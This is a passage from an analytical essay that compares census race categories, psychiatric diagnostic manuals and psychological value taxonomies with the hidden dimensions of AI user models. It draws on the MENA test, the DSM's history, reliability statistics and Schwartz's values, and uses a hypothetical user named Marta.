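| Armenian | 90.8% White | 79.0% White, 12.6% MENA |
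| Somali | 96.2% Black | 94.2% Black, 0.0% MENA |
| Sudanese | 98.4% Black | 87.2% Black, 8.0% MENA |

The experiment is good evidence that a form can lack a category people would choose, even when no one leaves the question blank. Iranians who ticked White on the version without a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category were much like those who ticked MENA on the other version. If the Bureau had sent the old form to ten times as many households, it would only have gotten a more precise estimate of how many people tick White.

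But the test changed the printed examples as well as adding a MENA box. Forms without the box gave "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as examples of White, while forms with it listed them under MENA. Some of the shift may therefore come from people following the examples. "Somali" appeared as an example under Black, so the 0.0% is weak evidence that Somalis would reject the new category if the form did not list Somali under any category. OMB still cited these figures when it declined to list Armenians, Somalis or Sudanese under MENA, though it called for more research on all three.

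Some interviewees also called themselves MENA in conversation but had not done so anywhere on the form, even when it had a MENA box. Bentley and Jones suggest that the term was unfamiliar, that the sample was small, or that people with several backgrounds give different answers on different days.

For Hispanic respondents, the combined question worked much as the researchers had hoped. About 70% of them ticked only Hispanic, and fewer people chose "Some Other Race". Critics worried that Afro-Latinos would stop reporting that they were Black. The test found no significant difference, but in later interviews about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only Hispanic on the combined question, although they had chosen both Hispanic and Black during recruitment. A form that suits most Latinos better could still lose information about Afro-Latinos.

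### The 2024 revision and its uncertain future

The first Trump administration stalled the plan to change the federal standard for race and ethnicity data before the 2020 census. According to the Census Bureau's *Reporting of Middle Eastern and North African Responses in the 2020 Census*, the census form instead listed Lebanese and Egyptian as examples under White and added a space for details. The Biden administration revived the review. Officials received more than 20,000 written comments, held 94 listening sessions and consulted tribal leaders, whose nations have their own claims to control data about their citizens. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget adopted a combined race and ethnicity question, with Middle Eastern or North African as its seventh main category.

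Most people who commented on the subject also wanted the government to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States, but OMB postponed the decision. Supporters disagreed about what to call the group, and some civil rights organizations feared that the change would make Black immigrants harder to count.

Agreeing on a category's name does not settle who belongs to it. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) estimate that the group had between 3.1 and 5.2 million members in 2024, depending on how they combined ancestry, race and other facts.

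In early December 2026 the 2024 standard is still in force, but its effect on the census is in doubt. OMB (2025) confirmed the standard but pushed back its deadlines, so agencies now have until September 2029 to comply. OMB (2026) gave them another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. Some agencies have already changed their surveys. The Census Bureau had planned to change the 2027 American Community Survey, but in May 2026 it announced that it would keep the 1997 categories (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026).

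In September the Census Bureau went much further, proposing in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 count altogether, on the grounds that a count for dividing up seats in Congress should be "colorblind". The American Community Survey could still ask about them, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), but that survey does not count the whole population. The main objection, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), is that the change would leave officials with weaker data for drawing voting districts and enforcing laws against discrimination.

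The comment period closed on November 2 with nearly 150,000 submissions. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that most opposed the rule, which also covers citizenship and residence. The Bureau must send Congress its planned topics by April 2027. Until then, and perhaps until the courts have ruled, nobody can say whether the 2030 form will have the 2024 categories, the 1997 ones or none.

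### Brazil, France and India

In a 1976 national household survey, Brazil's statistics agency, IBGE, asked people their color twice, first in an open question and then with the official options of white, black, brown (*parda*) and yellow. People answered the open question with about 136 different terms, but the six or seven most common covered about 95% of respondents. A short list of people's own terms could therefore have covered nearly everyone, but the official list omitted one of the most popular, *morena*, a flexible word for brown or dark coloring.

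India had less success with open answers. It last published a full count of castes from the 1931 census. Since independence, the census has counted only the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups for which the constitution reserves seats and jobs. In a separate survey in 2011, enumerators wrote down whatever caste names people gave. The government later told the Supreme Court that the survey had recorded about 4.6 million names, compared with 4,147 in 1931. Many were spelling variants, surnames or names of subgroups, and the government never published the caste totals.

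In April 2025 India's government decided to include caste in the next census, and the main count is scheduled for February 2027. When a census asks an open-ended question, officials can leave the choice of categories until the answers are coded, when the public is less likely to be watching.

France does not count its residents by ethnicity. A 1978 law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use facts such as birthplace and nationality but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. The census asks about nationality and place of birth and, since 2025, has included an optional question about where people's parents were born. The census cannot distinguish the French-born grandchildren of Algerian immigrants from anyone else whose parents were born in France.

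Supporters of the French approach argue that official categories harden the divisions they describe, and they can point to the Vichy government's registers of Jews. But employers can still discriminate by name or skin color whatever the census asks, and researchers have to measure this indirectly, such as by sending out matching job applications under different names. Leaving a category out protects people best when the main danger comes from whoever holds the records, and does much less for people who need evidence of discrimination.

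### How far the comparison with user models holds

Anyone can read a census form and object to its categories, but a user can't object to the dimensions a company uses to describe her if the company keeps them hidden. Public debate is slow, however. OMB's 1997 race and ethnicity categories lasted 27 years before it revised them, and the Census Bureau still uses the 1997 version. A company could add a dimension to its user models in a day, or remove one without anyone outside noticing.

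A census affects people mainly through totals, while a user model affects the next answer an individual receives. If one Iranian American ticks White, little harm comes to that person, and under OMB's standard the categories are not to determine eligibility for federal programs. Marta, however, can get poor advice because the system has misclassified her sense of duty as a dislike of short answers. Since nobody publishes totals for user models, she is unlikely to learn that thousands of others have had the same experience.

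Many user models resemble the census before 1960 in that someone other than the person does the classifying. The system infers a person's traits from purchases or messages, much as an enumerator in 1890 inferred ancestry from a face, and the person may never see the entry. Letting people describe themselves would correct some errors, but they might still lack a suitable category. Americans have mostly chosen their own race on the census for half a century, and millions of them still couldn't find a category that fit.

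Developers could easily copy the Census Bureau's 2015 test of a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) box. They might add "family duty" to the profiles of a random half of their users and see which existing scores change. If "respect for tradition" fell in that half, it had probably been standing in for family duty. To avoid the 2015 test's weakness, developers would have to keep the definitions of the other dimensions the same in both halves. Somebody would still have to suggest the new dimension. The bureau tested the MENA box after community leaders had spent about 20 years asking for one.

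User models could also include a residual "other" category, as the census does. PrefPalette has none, so if a community likes a comment for a reason outside its nineteen attributes, the attention shares don't show it. The "unknown" option in the bank-scale profiling system marks customers about whom the system lacks information, whereas "other" marks people who gave an answer that fits none of the named categories. OMB treated the growing number of "other" answers as one of its main signs that the categories no longer matched how people saw themselves.

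## Diagnostic manuals: classifying people who respond to the label

The first standard list of mental disorders in the United States was also made for a census. The Census Bureau wanted to estimate how common these disorders were in 1920, but each institution had its own diagnoses. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes the resulting manual, which listed 21 disorders, 19 of them psychotic, and which American psychiatrists largely ignored. By the 1950s the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the veterans' hospitals and the prisons were using five official systems among them.

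The American Psychiatric Association (APA) set out to replace all five. Its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), first published in 1952, lists the conditions that count as mental disorders. Since 1980 it has also given criteria for each, such as which symptoms a person must have and for how long. The APA appoints the committees that write the manual. For the first edition, it sent drafts to 520 psychiatrists, and 241 replied. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the other main manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine. Governments approve each edition and use it to count illnesses and deaths.

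### Why a category is hard to remove

Other institutions soon come to depend on a diagnosis. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, point out that insurers need codes to process claims and health officials need to know how common each condition is. Researchers who specialize in a diagnosis may not want to lose it. Courts use the manuals too. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court drew on the DSM when it ruled that Florida could not use a rigid IQ cutoff to decide which prisoners it could execute.

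When the APA merged Asperger's disorder into a broader autism diagnosis in 2013, many people feared losing services. The APA therefore instructed clinicians to give the new diagnosis to anyone with a well-established Asperger's diagnosis. Dimensions in user models can probably persist for similar reasons, as the inherited schema of the bank-scale profiling system suggests.

### How homosexuality left the DSM

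The first DSM listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a sexual deviation. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) explains that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mainly from patients who came to them for treatment, and some theorists had studied prisoners. Researchers who studied other groups got different results. In a 1957 paper, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men.

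Most psychiatrists ignored this research until gay activists confronted them with it. Activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the APA responded by giving them places on panels. Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings told psychiatrists about the stigma the diagnosis caused. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, joined them in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous", because being openly gay could have damaged his career.

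Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who worked on the APA's classification, found that nearly all the other diagnoses regularly involved distress or a general impairment in social functioning, while homosexuality often involved neither. He proposed that a mental disorder must have at least one of these features. The APA's board accepted his proposal in December 1973 by 13 votes to 0, with two abstentions, according to Psychiatric News' *Trailblazing Psychiatrist Leaves Legacy of Social Caring*.

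Opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, collected 234 signatures and forced a vote of the whole membership. The APA Foundation gives the count as 5,854 for the board's decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. The usual figure of 58% support includes the abstentions; without them, it is 61%. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, put the number of eligible voters at 17,910, which makes the turnout 56%, although opponents later claimed that only a quarter had voted. The eight psychiatrists in the headline objected because a gay rights organization had conceived and paid for a letter, signed by APA leaders, that urged members to uphold the decision.

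The APA replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose attraction to their own sex distressed them and who wanted to change. In 1980 this became "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a mental disorder, and the APA removed the diagnosis in 1987. Distress about sexual orientation remained until 2013 as an example under a residual category, "sexual disorder not otherwise specified".

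### Politics or evidence?

Opponents called the 1973 decision a surrender to political pressure, and the timing partly supports them. Hooker's study was already 16 years old. Alfred Freedman, who led the board, had won the APA presidency by three votes out of about 9,000. Accounts differ on how carefully the experts reviewed the proposal. Drescher writes that the APA's Nomenclature Committee agreed to it, while Zachar and Kendler write that Spitzer expected the committee to refuse and bypassed it.

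But the evidence was real. The protesters got psychiatrists to look at people outside their own clinics, whereas the old diagnosis rested on a badly skewed sample.

The evidence alone still could not settle the question. Someone who defined a disorder as any departure from reproductive heterosexuality could accept all of Hooker's results and keep the diagnosis. Psychiatrists had to decide what counts as a disorder, which is partly a judgment about which differences between people are bad for them. Judd Marmor, a psychoanalyst who supported the change, told TIME that calling homosexuality in itself an illness was "a moral judgment". Calling it healthy was also a moral judgment, although one with much better evidence behind it.

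Zachar and Kendler defend the use of votes in such cases. Astronomers voted in 2006 on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, because no measurement could determine which definition to adopt. Zachar and Kendler argue that when a field can't postpone a decision, well-informed experts should make it by a procedure that others can accept as fair. They also note that while Pluto is the same whatever astronomers call it, being gay is a different experience in a society that considers it an illness.

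### From gender identity disorder to gender incongruence

Gay people had little to lose when homosexuality stopped being a diagnosis, but transgender people who want hormones or surgery may need a diagnosis to get them. The people who revise the manuals have therefore had to weigh stigma against access to care.

*How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* (Crocq, 2022) traces how the diagnoses changed. The DSM introduced "transsexualism" and a separate childhood diagnosis in 1980, then merged them into "gender identity disorder" in 1994. In 2013, DSM-5 replaced this with "gender dysphoria", which classes significant distress or impairment connected with being transgender as a disorder, but not being transgender itself. The WHO went further in ICD-11, which governments approved in 2019. ICD-11 defines "gender incongruence" as a marked and persistent mismatch between a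 person's experienced gender and assigned sex, and moves the diagnosis from the chapter on mental disorders to one on sexual health.

ICD-11 does not require distress. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood*, a study of WHO's proposals, quotes the drafting group's reasoning that some people who seek treatment, such as adolescents in an accepting environment, may be neither distressed nor impaired. A teenager with a supportive family could therefore meet the ICD's criteria but not the DSM's.

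WHO/Europe's *transgender health in the context of ICD-11* explains that keeping a category should protect access to care and insurance coverage, while moving it should reduce stigma. GATE (2018), a trans advocacy organization, welcomed the move but objected that the argument about stigma treats stigma against people with mental disorders as natural and overlooks trans people who have such disorders.

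### Agreement between clinicians

By 1970, hospitals in New York were diagnosing schizophrenia much more often than hospitals in London. An international study found that the difference came mostly from how doctors diagnosed patients. London doctors would have diagnosed many of the patients diagnosed with schizophrenia in New York as having manic-depressive illness.

Spitzer led the work on the third edition, DSM-III (1980), which used explicit criteria to try to improve reliability, the degree to which clinicians reach the same diagnosis. Earlier editions had assumed psychoanalytic causes for many disorders, but DSM-III mostly left causes out and described symptoms that different clinicians could recognize. Validity, whether a diagnosis picks out a real and coherent condition, is harder to establish.

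A diagnosis can be reliable and still be worthless. In the nineteenth century an American doctor proposed "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Doctors could have agreed perfectly on who had tried to escape, even though the disease did not exist.

The usual measure of reliability is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two clinicians agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each clinician diagnoses depression in 20 of the same 100 patients. By chance they would both say yes in 4% of cases and both say no in 64%, so pₑ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 patients, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

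Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, collect kappas from earlier studies, including the field trials in which the APA tried out new editions:

| Diagnosis | 1970s review, before DSM-III | DSM-III field trials | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Affective disorders as a group | 0.41 | 0.83 | no group figure |
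| Bipolar I disorder | no separate figure | no separate figure | 0.56 |
| Depression | no separate figure | no separate figure | 0.28 |
| Anxiety (DSM-5: generalized anxiety disorder) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The apparent collapse after DSM-III is partly due to method, because the DSM-III trials used broader diagnostic groups, which clinicians agree on more easily than specific diagnoses. Some DSM-5 diagnoses also did well. Seemüller, writing in *DSM-5: a collection of psychiatrist views*, cites a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. But the standards fell too. In the 1970s Spitzer and a colleague considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, while the DSM-5 researchers called 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

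Boberg and colleagues tested agreement under the ICD's tenth edition by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. The doctors scored 0.48 on a measure similar to kappa, and two doctors agreed about 55% of the time. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more. For bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors gave the expected diagnosis, but for the three schizophrenia cases the figure ranged from 37% to 54%. Written cases leave out the interview, where doctors might learn more or disagree more. Even so, the result suggests that a written definition of "respect for tradition" may not make annotators apply it alike.

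### Dimensions instead of categories

Symptom checklists also put quite different people in one category. A DSM-5 diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine, and 29 of these include neither core symptom, which leaves 227 combinations that fit the same diagnosis. Two patients can share the diagnosis and have only one symptom in common.

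Some researchers would therefore replace categories with scores. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which Roman Kotov and colleagues published in 2017, uses statistics on which symptoms occur together to group symptoms into syndromes and syndromes into broad spectra, such as "internalizing", which includes much of depression and anxiety. A person gets a score on each spectrum instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis. But the statistics can only group symptoms that somebody has put on a questionnaire, so HiTOP also depends on earlier choices about what to ask.

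The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a research framework that the US National Institute of Mental Health introduced around 2010, let scientists study functions such as responses to threat or reward without first sorting participants by DSM diagnosis. The evidence ranges from genes and brain circuits to self-reports. In 2013 the institute's director, Thomas Insel, criticized the DSM's lack of validity and said the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. But RDoC has not replaced the DSM in ordinary practice. Clinicians have to decide whether to treat and insurers whether to pay, so someone would still have to set cutoffs on any dimensional scores.

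The APA's own plans borrow from both. After a year of debate, a committee that it set up in 2024 published five papers in January 2026. American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes an assessment in four parts:

- the person's circumstances, functioning and quality of life
- biological factors, including any useful biomarkers
- diagnoses, which can be more or less specific
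- features that cut across diagnoses

The committee would also change "Statistical" in the manual's name to "Scientific". The APA plans to make the next edition an online "living document" that it can update more easily, though it has set no strict timeline, according to WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) objects that the plans largely overlook validity. Measuring more things about a patient will not show that the central diagnosis is sound.

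### The looping effect

Hacking's looping effect, which the history of the "Hispanic" category has already illustrated, is clearest in psychiatry. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, retells his main case, multiple personality. It can be set out in steps:

1. Experts describe a kind of person. In the 1950s psychiatrists reported on a patient known as Eve, who had three personalities.
2. The description reaches other people. A film about Eve played in theaters.
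3. Some of them come to fit it. More patients received the diagnosis, and most had three personalities, like Eve.
4. The experts' picture of the condition changes, and the process starts again. A book and a film told the story of Sybil, who had sixteen personalities, and the average number in new cases rose to about sixteen.

The numbers fit Hacking's account, but they don't show whether patients or psychiatrists changed. Psychiatrists also knew about Eve and Sybil, and one who expects sixteen personalities may keep looking after finding three. Both groups probably changed. The APA made multiple personality an official diagnosis in 1980 and renamed it dissociative identity disorder in 1994.

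People can also push back against a label. Hacking gives the example of gay liberation, in which people classified by doctors took over the classification and changed its meaning.

Hacking concluded that kinds of people are "moving targets", unlike the "indifferent" kinds of physics or chemistry, which do not react to their names. Three philosophers have disputed this contrast. Rachel Cooper, in *Why Hacking Is Wrong About Human Kinds* (2004), accepts that people respond to ideas about themselves but denies that this stops a type of person from being a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone names it. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Interactive Kinds* (2010), argues that looping is not unique to humans. Dog breeders, for example, change a breed by acting on an idea of what it should be. Jonathan Tsou (2007) argues that biology limits looping in some disorders. If schizophrenia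 has stable biological causes, its main symptoms will persist however people react to the diagnosis.

These objections concern the consequences of looping, and none shows that looping doesn't happen. Tsou's is the most useful for user models because it implies that some dimensions will loop more than others. Marta may try to live up to a label such as "traditional", or rebel against it. She would probably react much less to a record that she reads slowly in English.

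### Patients and the drafting of diagnoses

People who respond to a diagnosis may notice problems with it before the experts do. Yet patients have had little formal part in writing the DSM. Gay activists spoke at the APA's meetings, but only psychiatrists voted. For DSM-5, the APA posted drafts online and received thousands of comments, but the committees were free to decide what to do with them.

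Corinna Hackmann and colleagues (2019) asked 157 people in Britain, India and the United States to comment on WHO's draft ICD-11 descriptions of conditions they had been diagnosed with. Participants thought the drafts focused on what an observer could see and neglected what the conditions felt like.

In *Epistemic Injustice and Psychiatric Classification* (2019), Anke Bueter gives two reasons for including patients when revising diagnostic manuals. Diagnostic criteria contain value judgments, on which psychiatrists have no special authority. Patients also know things from experience that can expose incomplete or inaccurate criteria. Bueter considers it an injustice to rule out their testimony in advance on the mistaken assumption that it is irrelevant. In *Participatory Interactive Objectivity in Psychiatry* (2022), Şerife Tekin stresses the scientific benefit. She argues that revising a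 manual without patients produces a worse manual than revising it with them, even if nobody has a right to take part.

One objection to involving patients is that they have a stake in the outcome, since they may fear losing treatment or benefits. Experts have a stake too; Zachar and Kendler note that many specialists on homosexuality did not want to lose their specialty. A harder problem is that patients disagree with one another, and those who volunteer may not be typical. This is a reason to recruit patients widely rather than leave them out.

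The APA now says it wants input from people with psychiatric conditions on the next manual. Bueter's and Tekin's arguments suggest that the APA should ask them early, while the committee is still deciding what to measure. Patients who see only a finished draft can correct its wording, but they will find it much harder to add something it leaves out.

### Whether user models loop

A patient usually hears a diagnosis from a doctor, but most people never see their user model. Looping could start if a company showed it to them. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022) had 368 American social media users read about a platform that infers its users' interests, politics, religion and personality and stores the results in a profile. Participants then rated statements about how they would react if they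 could see their own profile.

Most said they would compare the profile with their own view of themselves (84.1%), but few expected it to make them reevaluate themselves (21.5%). Fewer still expected this for their political stance (11.5%) or religious beliefs (9.2%). More people thought the profile could influence smaller matters. About 41% would look to it for new interests, and 35% thought its predictions could affect what they bought. Nine in ten wanted the right to correct errors, but only 60% said they would be motivated to do so.

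Nobody in the study saw a real profile, so these figures measure only what people predict about themselves. Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge that participants may be overconfident. Few people, for instance, would predict that a film could change how many personalities they have. A better test would show users their profiles with one harmless, randomly chosen entry included, and check months later whether they had come to match that entry.

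In related experiments, Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek found in *An Audience of One* (2016) that people who believed an ad had targeted them because of their past behavior took it as a description of themselves. For example, an ad for an environmentally friendly product could make them feel more environmentally conscious. The effect depended on the label being at least plausible. People can evidently respond to a profile they have never seen if they can guess it from what the system shows them.

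A hidden profile might also change someone who never thinks about it. Suppose Marta's assistant has no dimension for family duty and has recorded that she dislikes short answers. It gives her long ones, and over time she may come to prefer them. That would be a looping effect, because Marta has changed. But the record can also seem to be confirmed when she hasn't changed, because if every answer on offer is long, every answer she picks will be long. To tell the difference, developers could occasionally offer her a short and a long answer that are equally respectful of tradition. If she still picks the short one 62% of the time, as she did at the start, only the record has changed.

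Fellows worries that AI systems slow down the kind of looping in which people resist a label and change it, because a program that imitates a person does not react to a challenge the way a person would. Developers can retrain a program, so this need not be permanent, but users have to know what to challenge. Gay activists could read their diagnosis in a published manual and knew which meetings to disrupt, but people with a hidden profile can't read it and don't know where to object to it.

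## Lists of human values and whether they fit everyone

Many dimensions in user models come from psychology. Ten of PrefPalette's attributes are from Schwartz's theory of values, and the user simulator in *Know You First and Be You Better* describes people by the Big Five personality traits. Once one project adopts a list, others have a practical reason to use the same one. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests how well software detects Schwartz's values in news articles and political manifestos. Yeste and Rosso chose his list over a rival because it draws finer distinctions and their benchmark already used it.

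Other developers borrow survey data along with the dimensions. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn answers from a 92-country values survey into about 500,000 preference comparisons, representing people in 20 of the countries. They kept the 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and dropped 18 others, including some about personal practices such as attending religious services. They tested their trained models using nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies.

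### How researchers make a list

Psychologists usually make a list of human values by writing questions, called items, and asking several hundred or several thousand people to answer them. They then reduce the answers to a few dimensions and name each one.

The usual method of reduction is factor analysis, which treats a person's answer to an item as a sum:

answer = τ + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

Each f is the person's position on an unseen dimension that affects many answers. Each λ, called a loading, measures how strongly this item reflects that dimension. τ is the expected answer from someone whose position on every dimension is zero, and e is whatever affects this answer alone. Researchers choose the number of dimensions, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the answers.

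Suppose people rate the importance of an exciting life, a varied life, obedience and politeness. The first two ratings correlate at 0.6, and so do the last two, but ratings from different pairs correlate at −0.2. Two dimensions account for this pattern. A researcher has to choose names for them, such as "stimulation" and "conformity", because the data contain only the ratings.

Multidimensional scaling uses the same correlations to draw a map. Each item is a point, and items that correlate strongly lie close together. Researchers then draw boundaries around groups of points.

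Both methods start from a table in which each item has a row and a column. If nobody wrote an item about duty to parents, no calculation on the table can produce a dimension of family duty. Family duty might still affect other answers, for instance by leading people to rate politeness higher, but researchers would then see it only as part of conformity.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz built on the work of the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who had chosen 36 values by trimming a much longer list drawn from published research, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. Schwartz wanted to use a theory to decide in advance which values to ask about. He started from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. He derived conformity, for example, from the fact that groups can't function smoothly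 unless people restrain impulses that would hurt others.

*Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* reports seven types of values in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States, the same seven found earlier in Germany and Israel. By 1992, Schwartz's list had grown to ten types.

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as power and achievement, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two axes summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement.

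*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) tested this on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. Participants rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz mapped the values separately for each sample.

The first of the two axes appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the second in 94. The ten separate values appeared less consistently. All ten formed distinct regions in only 29% of samples, although in 84% each value was either distinct or mixed only with a neighboring one, as the theory allows.

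Schwartz also counted how many swaps of neighboring values would put each sample into the predicted order. A sample that needed seven or more would be hard to distinguish from a random order. The median was 1.7 swaps, and the fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Dutch teachers needed 0.5 swaps (he counted some small displacements as half a swap) and Indian students needed 6.5. Within China, teachers in Guangzhou needed 1.5 and teachers in Hebei needed 6, so country alone doesn't explain the misfits.

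The circle describes how values go together across many people, but an individual can be an exception. Marta may love novelty and respect tradition. A user model with ten separate scores can record both, but one that keeps only a single score from openness to conservation would put her in the middle, with people who care little about either.

### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, and included items for it. He dropped it because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples, even after he relaxed the criterion. He kept conformity, which formed a distinct region in 60% of samples and shared one with neighboring values in nearly all the others.

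Dropping spirituality was reasonable for a theory of what all people have in common. It could be a mistake for an assistant, which may serve people like those in the roughly 41 samples where spirituality was a separate value as well as people like those in the other 56.

To look for values he had missed, Schwartz encouraged local researchers to add values from their own cultures, and 19 samples included some. Nearly all the additions fell where the theory predicted, such as chastity under tradition. The exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed its own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. This evidence is useful but limited, because a new region needs several related items, so a single added value can only join an existing region.

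Later work showed that the values researchers find depend on the items in their survey. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) re-examined maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. On the maps from samples that had answered the original survey, the items about social recognition and preserving one's public image stood apart from the other power items, and the researchers named the pair "face". Other samples had answered a newer 40-item questionnaire with no items about face, so face could not appear on their maps.

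The same review found that "tradition" had been measuring two things. Of the four tradition items in the 40-item questionnaire, two concern customs and religion, and two concern modesty and being satisfied with what one has. The researchers made humility a separate value. Before that, someone who answered 6 on the six-point scale to both items about customs and religion and 2 to the other two got the same average for tradition, 4, as someone who gave the opposite answers.

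The refined theory has 19 values. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division of the circle was "arbitrary", much as one can divide a color wheel into more or fewer colors. A finer division can still predict attitudes better. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference. A single "security" score, like PrefPalette's, can't show which kind of security a person values.

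Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries, none in East or South Asia, Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were university students. Wang, Zhu and colleagues later gave a revised questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all 19 values consistently (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, 2025). This supports the 19 values but doesn't show that a questionnaire written in China would have produced the same list.

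### Different authors, different people

The psychologist Michael Bond tried that experiment in the 1980s. The best-known comparison of national cultures at the time was Geert Hofstede's, based on about 116,000 questionnaires from IBM employees. In 1980 Hofstede described 40 countries on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism and masculinity.

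Bond, who worked in Hong Kong, asked Chinese social scientists to name values fundamental to Chinese people. He turned their answers into a 40-item Chinese Value Survey, with items such as filial piety, thrift and having a sense of shame. He and his collaborators gave it to students in 22 countries and published the results in 1987 under the group name Chinese Culture Connection.

They also found four dimensions. Three correlated with Hofstede's dimensions, but the fourth, "Confucian work dynamism", did not. It set values such as persistence and thrift against others such as respect for tradition and protecting one's face. No dimension in the Chinese survey corresponded to Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede later added Bond's dimension to his list as "long-term orientation", and it is now one of the 31 values in VISPA.

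The two studies surveyed different kinds of people, so the items may not explain the whole difference. Both also compared country averages. A dimension that separates Japan from Brazil may be of little use for distinguishing two Brazilians, which is what a user model has to do.

Schwartz replied that virtually all the items on such lists, including those in the Chinese survey, fit under one of his ten values. But fitting an item under a value doesn't show that people treat the two as the same thing. In his survey, "honoring parents and elders" counts toward conformity and "family security" counts toward security. Marta's sense of what she owes her parents would therefore be split between two scores, neither of which is mainly about parents. Some researchers prefer to measure this sense of duty, called filial piety, directly. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review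 of the field, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and 13 that measured filial piety.

Moral foundations theory originally sorted moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the list using new questionnaire items and data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The paper split fairness into equality, or treating people the same, and proportionality, or rewarding people according to what they contribute.

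Separating equality from proportionality matters because they appeal to different people. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), liberals scored higher on equality and conservatives on proportionality. A user model with one score for fairness could give the same number to someone who wants equal bonuses and someone who wants bonuses based on performance.

The supplement to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* explains that the researchers wrote items for all six foundations before they began the first analysis, so the split between equality and proportionality did not come from the data alone. The first study, with 3,360 people, could then test whether the two were distinct. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* also supports the five original foundations in 30 societies, although item loadings differed between WEIRD and other cultures. A list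 can therefore fit the answers well even if one of its dimensions combines two concerns.

Most of the evidence for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) came from literate, urban people. In *How universal is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) translated a standard 44-item questionnaire for the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon and are mostly unable to read. The answers of 632 men and women did not robustly support five factors and fitted two better. *Personality traits across countries* identifies these two as pro-sociality and industriousness.

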